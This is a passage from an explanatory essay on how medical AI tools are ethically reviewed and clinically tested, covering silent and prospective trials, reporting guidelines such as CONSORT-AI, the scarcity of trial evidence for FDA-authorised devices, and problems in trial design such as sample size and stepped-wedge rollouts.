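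But a hospital doesn't need 50 cases to notice that a model flags everybody. A sensible requirement might therefore combine a short local trial, to catch obvious faults, with pooled results from many hospitals, to measure accuracy in smaller groups. Requiring every hospital to do both on its own would probably keep useful tools out of those with the fewest specialists.

### Letting the tool affect care

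In prospective clinical evaluation, clinicians see the tool's outputs and can act on them, so the tool can now worsen patients' treatment as well as improve it. This stage can show whether the tool changes decisions and outcomes. Eto and colleagues want boards to review this stage most strictly. Professionals and participants must be able to contest or override the software without penalty, and participants should normally know that AI is involved. Researchers also need a monitoring plan, with thresholds set beforehand for changing or stopping the study, and a plan for switching the tool off when the study ends.

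The evidence that this kind of review protects people better is weak. Eto and colleagues report that at least 21 institutions have adopted or adapted their framework, and that reviewers who use it feel more confident, but neither finding shows that participants are better protected. They criticise an earlier set of AI questions for the same weakness, because its pilot in the US Veterans Affairs system measured reviewers' attitudes.

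**Equipoise** becomes more credible after a silent trial. If the kidney model had gone straight from stored data to a trial on patients, experts would have debated its merits based on an AUC of 0.90, even though it could not tell one kidney from another on the new images. After the silent trial, the real uncertainty was whether a fairly accurate model would improve these infants' care.

Software also changes faster than most drugs do. If the alert's developers produced a clearly better version halfway through a trial, switching to it would mean that neither version got a full test. Keeping the old version would mean that some children received alerts from software its developers thought inferior. London's minimum standard of care for participants does not rule out every delay in switching, since ordinary care may still meet that standard. But the board would want a rule for updates before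 the first child enters the trial.

Consent is more practical for the kidney model than for a ward-wide alert, because the model's output concerns one child, whose family can decline it. Kwong and colleagues surveyed families after clinic visits, and 68% of the 44 respondents supported the use of AI in their care. Others worried that it would replace contact with the doctor, or felt they knew too little about it. The questionnaire had few respondents and had not been validated, so the percentage is only a rough guide. Still, the responses suggest that a consent conversation should tell families that a doctor will still see their child, and that most of the model's positive results are false alarms.

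Asking for consent can create a fairness problem. If nearly a third of families declined and they came disproportionately from one community, researchers would learn less about how well the model served that community. Waiving consent would include their children, but it would override the families who had most reason to be wary. Researchers could do better by finding out why families refuse and recruiting at more hospitals. They should also decide before the trial which groups need enough patients for a separate analysis, rather than find out afterwards that a group was too small.

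### The commentaries and the reply

The *American Journal of Bioethics* published the 2022 framework with commentaries. Several commentators doubted that existing ethics rules protect the communities most exposed to biased models, according to the NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory's *Ethics Core Members Pen Guest Editorial for AJOB Focus on Machine Learning* (2022). A silent trial can show that a model performs badly for such a community if enough of its members attend the hospital, but it cannot help people who never get there or who had no say in which problem the developers chose to solve.

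Another commentary, *Scaling up the Research Ethics Framework for Healthcare Machine Learning* (2022), discussed the position of low- and middle-income countries and drew attention to global governance. The staged approach is hardest to apply where hospitals lack the data systems to run a model silently. These hospitals may have to rely on results from richer countries, even though differences in patients and equipment make those results unreliable.

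Levi and colleagues liked the silent and clinical stages and directed most of their criticism at the exploratory one. As a remedy, they described the Ethics and Society Review they had introduced at Stanford. Researchers who win a grant from the university's AI institute must first write down their project's main risks to society and how they will reduce them. A panel from several disciplines then discusses the statement with them, and the institute releases the money only when the process is complete. The discussion therefore happens before researchers have settled on their data and design. But the review relies on the institute's control of the money, so it can't compel a company that pays for its own development to take part, which was one of the gaps that worried Levi and colleagues.

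Anderson, McCradden and Stephenson (2022) replied to critics in *Response to Open Peer Commentaries: On Social Harms, Big Tech, and Institutional Accountability*. McCradden's later work takes up some of the same concerns. CANAIRI, for example, is working with the Aboriginal Health Unit of the Women's and Children's Health Network in Adelaide. A hospital that insisted on a translational trial before buying software would have some power over private developers, regardless of who had paid for the early work.

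## Are medical AI tools being tested in trials, and can trials settle whether they help?

Trials of medical AI were rare when McCradden first made her case. Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues searched the US registry ClinicalTrials.gov in May 2019 and found 316 trials of AI, of which 62 were complete and seven had published results (*Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, 2020). Researchers have since published many more trials, dozens of them randomised. But few of the medical AI products on the US market seem to have been tested in such a trial, and the existing trials are often hard to interpret.

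### What the reporting guidelines ask for

Researchers can use three checklists to describe studies of AI. SPIRIT-AI, from *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, covers the protocol, the plan written before a trial begins. CONSORT-AI, the subject of the paper by Liu and colleagues, covers the report published afterwards. DECIDE-AI covers smaller studies in which clinicians first use a decision support tool on real patients, which often focus mainly on how people work with the tool. This checklist, published by Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, has 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones.

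CONSORT-AI adds 14 items to the standard checklist for reporting randomised trials. If the children's hospital ran a trial of its alert, it would have to report which version of the software it used, what happened when a blood result was missing, and how nurses used the alert's messages in their decisions. It would also have to describe any analysis of the software's errors and state whether other researchers could access the software.

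Under another item, researchers should report entry criteria for the data as well as for the patients. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trials of artificial intelligence interventions* gives the example of a system that diagnoses osteoarthritis from knee X-rays. The researchers would report the ages of eligible patients and the minimum image quality the system needed. Without the image requirement, readers can't tell whether the system works only in ideal conditions. This can matter a lot, as it did at the German hospital where IDx-DR gave no result for more than a third of patients.

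These rules govern how trials are reported and don't oblige anyone to run one. A hospital that installs the alert without a study breaks none of them, and a poorly designed trial can satisfy every item if its report describes the faults accurately. Liu and colleagues present the list as a minimum. They also left out systems that keep learning after installation, because they knew of no tangible examples in healthcare.

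### How well published trials follow them

In *Ensuring quality and safety in artificial intelligence (AI) for healthcare*, the University of Birmingham said that future trials would be "expected – and even required" to use the new guidelines. Two years later, few journals required them. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* (Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2024), which McCradden co-authored, examined 65 randomised trials published between September 2020 and September 2022. Of the 52 journals that published them, two required CONSORT-AI and one recommended it. Only ten trials reported using it.

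The median trial nevertheless met 90% of the checklist. That figure somewhat overstates how good the reporting was, because 37 of the 51 items came from the older general checklist and items that did not apply counted as met. Only 31% of trials gave access to the full protocol, which readers need to check whether the researchers changed their plans, and only 42% said whether anyone else could obtain the software or its code.

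Worst of all, only 20% stated the version of the algorithm. Epic's second sepsis model did much better than its first, so a hospital would learn little from a trial of "the Epic model" unless the report gave the version. Martindale and colleagues note that companies are now bringing products to market with evidence published years earlier. A buyer can't match that evidence to the product if neither has a version number.

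McCradden has also wanted these guidelines to cover ethics, and Sounderajah, McCradden, Liu and colleagues (2022) called for this in *Ethics methods are required as part of reporting guidelines for artificial intelligence*. *Ethical, legal, and social issues (ELSI) and reporting guidelines of AI research* later compared several guidelines with the World Health Organization's eleven considerations for developers, such as involving the people a tool will affect. By its count, CONSORT-AI covered about half. McCradden then helped to write CARE-AI, a separate ethics assessment tool that Ning, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *An ethics assessment tool for artificial intelligence implementation in healthcare*. A separate tool is easier to produce than a revised guideline, but journals that have been slow to require one checklist may also be slow to require a second.

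### How many authorised devices have a trial behind them

In the most recent census of AI devices, Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for evidence on all 1,357 that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They collected trial registration numbers from the FDA's online summaries, then searched PubMed, an index of medical papers, for publications linked to those numbers. They also searched it for the devices' names together with words such as "mortality" and "readmission".

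| Evidence found | Devices | Share of 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| Link to a registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted on the registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| Peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Patient-centred outcome | 3 | 0.2% |

A patient-centred outcome is a result that matters to patients directly, such as survival, serious illness or daily functioning. Abulibdeh and colleagues looked only at each trial's primary endpoint, the main result it was designed to measure, so they did not count a trial as having a patient-centred outcome if it recorded deaths only as a secondary result. Of the 34 trials, 28 had accuracy or another indirect measure as the primary endpoint. Four of the 34 were retrospective, although the paper's abstract describes all 34 as prospective.

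The census probably misses some trials. Abulibdeh and colleagues could not open every FDA summary, and a summary written at authorisation can't link to a trial that started later. For instance, the randomised trial of IDx-DR in young people appeared six years after the FDA authorised the system. Companies may also hold unpublished studies. But even if the census had missed nine out of every ten devices with patient-centred evidence, the true share would still be only about 2%.

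An earlier analysis used the FDA's summaries of 691 AI devices cleared up to July 2023. Six summaries reported data from a randomised trial, three reported patient outcomes, and nearly half did not state any study design. The counts from the two analyses agree well, but both rely on the FDA's summaries, so this one is not really an independent check on the other.

It is harder to show that missing evidence leads to harm. Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices, of which companies had recalled 43. At any given time, devices with no information about clinical studies had an estimated 1.39 times the recall rate of devices with published studies. The 95% credible interval, the range that probably contains the true ratio, ran from 0.84 to 3.52, which includes 1, or no difference. Ren and colleagues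 conclude that missing information is associated with more recalls, which is a stronger claim than their data support. Recalls are also a crude measure of harm, since a device can be useless to patients without malfunctioning.

### Why a company can skip the trial

Most AI devices, including 668 of the 691 in the earlier analysis, reach the US market through a route called 510(k). The company has to show that its product is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market, but generally doesn't have to show that it improves anyone's health. A new type of device with no such equivalent can use the De Novo route, which requires evidence that the device itself is safe and effective. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence.

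Abulibdeh and colleagues point out that gaps in evidence can pass down a chain of predicates. If the first device never had a trial, the tenth can still enter the market without one by resembling the ninth. Financial incentives add to the problem, they argue, because investors value a young company by whether it has obtained clearance, and insurers pay for cleared devices whether or not anyone has shown that they help.

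The equivalence standard also discourages companies from running trials. If one company spent three years proving that its alert saves lives, a competitor with a similar alert might be able to name the first as its predicate and reach the market without a comparable trial. The first company would have paid for evidence that helped its rival, unless hospitals insisted on seeing a trial of each product.

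Ordinary medical devices use the same routes as AI tools, and Abulibdeh and colleagues had no comparison group of devices without AI, so they can't say whether AI is tested less than other equipment. This complicates McCradden's demand for equal standards. AI tools are held to a lower standard than new drugs, but they may already be treated the same as other moderate-risk devices, in which case her argument becomes one for testing many devices better. The comparison with drugs seems more apt for a tool like the alert, since its benefit is as uncertain as a drug's and nobody can infer it from a similar product's accuracy.

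### What the published trials found

The randomised trials in the medical literature look much more encouraging than the device counts. Han, Acosta and colleagues (2024), in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, found 86 trials published between January 2018 and November 2023. In 70 of them (81%), the primary result favoured AI: 65 showed a significant improvement, and five met their goal of showing that AI was not appreciably worse than the alternative.

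The 81% figure is not the chance that a hospital's next purchase will work. In 46 of the trials, the primary endpoint was diagnostic yield or performance, such as how many growths a doctor found during a colonoscopy, and 54 took place at a single centre. Of the 86 trials, 37 were in gastroenterology, and four research groups ran 24 of those. Han and colleagues also think publication bias is likely, since trials with disappointing results are less likely to be published.

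The individual trials are more informative than the total. In one, showing oncologists a model's predictions of which patients would die soon led them to have more serious conversations with patients about their illness. In another, a model identified patients with an irregular heartbeat who were at high risk of stroke, but doctors did not prescribe more anticoagulants, the drugs that prevent clots. Testing the models' accuracy could not have predicted this difference. The effect on working time was just as unpredictable. Of the 52 trials that measured how long the work took, AI shortened it in 18 and lengthened it in 13.

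A newer review, *The Analytical Framework of Clinical Trials Evaluating Clinical Outcomes* (Zah, Grbic and colleagues, 2026), looked only at trials with clinical outcomes. It found 84 trials of AI-based digital health tools, most of them for conditions such as diabetes, muscle and joint problems, and mental illness. Trials that follow patients' health are less scarce than the FDA census suggests, though many of these tools are programs that patients use themselves. The quality of the trials was uneven. Nearly two thirds were open-label, meaning that everyone knew who was using the tool, about two fifths did not report calculating how many participants they needed, and only 21% assessed safety.

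### Doctors as a source of error

Genin and Grote (2021), in *Randomized Controlled Trials in Medical AI*, accept that randomised trials are necessary for testing AI but argue that they are not sufficient. A drug has the same chemical effect whoever gives it, but the effect of an AI tool depends on the clinician using it. Genin and Grote cite an experiment in which Philipp Tschandl and colleagues gave dermatologists an AI system for diagnosing skin cancer. Less experienced doctors gained a good deal from it, while experienced doctors gained little. When experienced doctors were already confident and changed their minds to agree with the system, it tended to mislead them.

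The early trials involved hundreds of patients but often only four to eight clinicians. If researchers randomly split three senior and three junior doctors into two groups of three, there are 20 ways to choose the group that gets the AI, and two of them put all the seniors in the same group. So there is a one in ten chance that the trial compares seniors with juniors as well as AI with no AI, however many patients take part.

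Genin and Grote prefer to assign patients to doctors first and then decide at random, for each patient, whether the doctor gets help from the AI, so that each doctor's results with the AI can be compared with her results without it. This method works well for a colonoscopy but not for the ward alert, which the hospital would have to test by randomising wards. That trial should include many wards and report how experienced each ward's staff are.

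Blinding is also difficult. In a drug trial, a dummy pill can keep doctors from knowing who received the treatment, but a doctor usually notices whether software is advising her. For a 2020 trial of software that marks possible polyps during colonoscopy, Pu Wang and colleagues built a sham version that marked bubbles, faeces and other harmless things. An observer watched the real or sham output on a second screen and pointed out each mark to the operating doctor with a laser. Genin and Grote think the sham made the real software look better than it was, because it deliberately distracted the doctors in the comparison group. They suggest that a hidden human expert could supply the alerts in the comparison group, with a third group of patients receiving no extra help.

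Clinicians may also try harder while a tool is new, or before they have learned its weaknesses. Genin and Grote recommend running trials for longer than a few weeks and tracking how the effect changes. They also recommend using interviews and observation, as well as statistics, to study how the tool changed diagnosis and treatment. These problems are good reasons to design trials better, but they are not reasons to prefer retrospective validation, which involves no clinicians.

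### Cost, delay and software that changes

The practical objections are more serious. A trial that measures something rare needs a great many patients. Suppose that the alert would cut the share of the children's hospital's inpatients who need unplanned intensive care from 2% to 1.5%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of children needed in each group is roughly

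n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is 0.02 and p₂ is 0.015. This gives about 10,800 children per group, or 21,600 in all. At 5,000 admissions a year, the trial would take more than four years, and longer still if the hospital randomised wards, because children on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes.

Abulibdeh and colleagues propose that, after clearance, companies run outcome trials with at least 2,000 patients. For the alert, a trial of that size would produce, on average, about 20 transfers in one group and 15 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The right size depends on how common the outcome is and how much the tool might change it, so a fixed minimum is a poor guide.

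Ten hospitals of the same size could admit 21,600 children in under six months. But the hospitals would have to agree on definitions, connect the alert to different records systems and train staff at every site. Abulibdeh and colleagues count these tasks among the main obstacles to such trials. They add that the version tested might be obsolete by the time the results arrived.

When software changes, an earlier trial's result becomes weaker evidence but may still be useful. If the new version of the alert flags nearly the same children at nearly the same time, the old trial is still good evidence about how nurses will use it. If it sends three times as many messages, nurses may respond differently, and the hospital needs a new study. Developers could specify in advance which changes would require one. The FDA already has a way to plan updates, the Predetermined Change Control Plan, which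 Abulibdeh and colleagues regard as a starting point. Comparing versions requires knowing which one the trial tested, and this information was missing for four trials in five.

### Results that may not travel

A good result in one hospital may not hold in the next. Genin and Grote describe how Google Health used its software for diabetic eye disease in eleven clinics in Thailand. The software rejected more than a fifth of the photographs because it accepted only high-quality ones and many clinics had poor lighting. Slow internet connections also caused problems. This was not a randomised trial, but the same problems could distort one. If researchers analysed only patients with usable photographs, they would mainly be studying patients from better-equipped clinics, who are probably richer. Researchers can avoid this by analysing all patients in the groups to which they were randomly assigned,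 including those without usable photographs.

Even an accurate average result from one set of hospitals may not apply to others. Larger trials at varied sites would help, and so would knowing why the tool worked. If an alert's success depended on dedicated nurses, as with Sepsis Watch, a hospital without them should expect less benefit unless it hires some. The hospital could also run a short silent trial to check the software and a rehearsal to check the staffing. Repeating the full randomised trial in every hospital would be wasteful, and McCradden's framework does not require it.

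### Trials inside ordinary care

Some trials can be cheaper because they take place during care the hospital would provide anyway. A pragmatic trial tests a tool in routine practice, with ordinary staff and patients. In a stepped-wedge trial, everyone eventually gets the tool, but in random order. A hospital testing an alert, for example, could switch it on in three wards in January, three more in March and so on, comparing wards that have it with wards still waiting. Because the wards are compared over the same months, the trial can separate the alert's effect from seasonal changes.

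*A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (Afshar, Resnik and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of this kind at the University of Wisconsin's hospitals and clinics. The tool was an AI scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. The health system had already decided to buy the licences and could not train everyone at once, so the trial randomised only the order in which 66 clinicians got access, in three waves over 24 weeks. The primary outcome was the clinicians' well-being, which is reasonable for a tool meant to reduce paperwork but does not show whether patients do better.

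The preparation itself uncovered a problem. During a pilot with 20 clinicians, the accuracy of the diagnoses recorded for billing and documentation fell from 79% to 35% because the hospital had changed its note template, which no longer listed the visit's diagnoses. Accuracy recovered after staff redesigned the template and trained the users. A test of the scribe's transcripts would have missed this problem, which came from how the hospital had fitted the scribe into its records.

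The stepped-wedge design also has drawbacks. Everyone has the tool by the end, so no comparison group remains for measuring long-term effects, and the last clinicians to start are observed only while the tool is new to them. A hospital that has promised access to everyone may also find it hard to stop if early results are bad. For the alert, which could distract nurses from other sick children, the board would want a stopping rule that overrides the rollout schedule.

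### Does every tool need a trial?

Running a randomised trial of every appointment reminder would waste money. Zah and colleagues note that some guidelines already ask for less evidence from simple tools that only provide information or support services, while tools used for diagnosis or treatment need high-quality trials. A randomised trial is not always the best design for a diagnostic tool. Han and colleagues suggest that researchers can measure the accuracy of software that reads still images by having the same patients' scans read with and without it. Differences between patients then can't affect the comparison, but this design can't show what happens to the patients afterwards.

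Requiring stronger evidence for riskier tools is consistent with McCradden's position, since her framework accepts observational studies and her argument concerns tools that change care. In an August 2026 editorial, *The Ethics of Integration*, Yiadom compares AI to new staffing models and triage protocols, and says hospitals should judge it by how it changes decisions and outcomes. Hospitals often change staffing and protocols without randomising anyone, so if the comparison holds, a well-planned before-and-after study might be enough for many AI tools.

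A tool's risk is hard to know in advance. Yiadom points out that even an accurate summary of a patient's records can change what a clinician pays attention to. A hospital might class a program that writes these summaries as low-risk because it looks like clerical help, but if doctors stopped reading the full record, the program could affect every diagnosis they made. The hospital could start with light monitoring, but it should also monitor what doctors stop doing.
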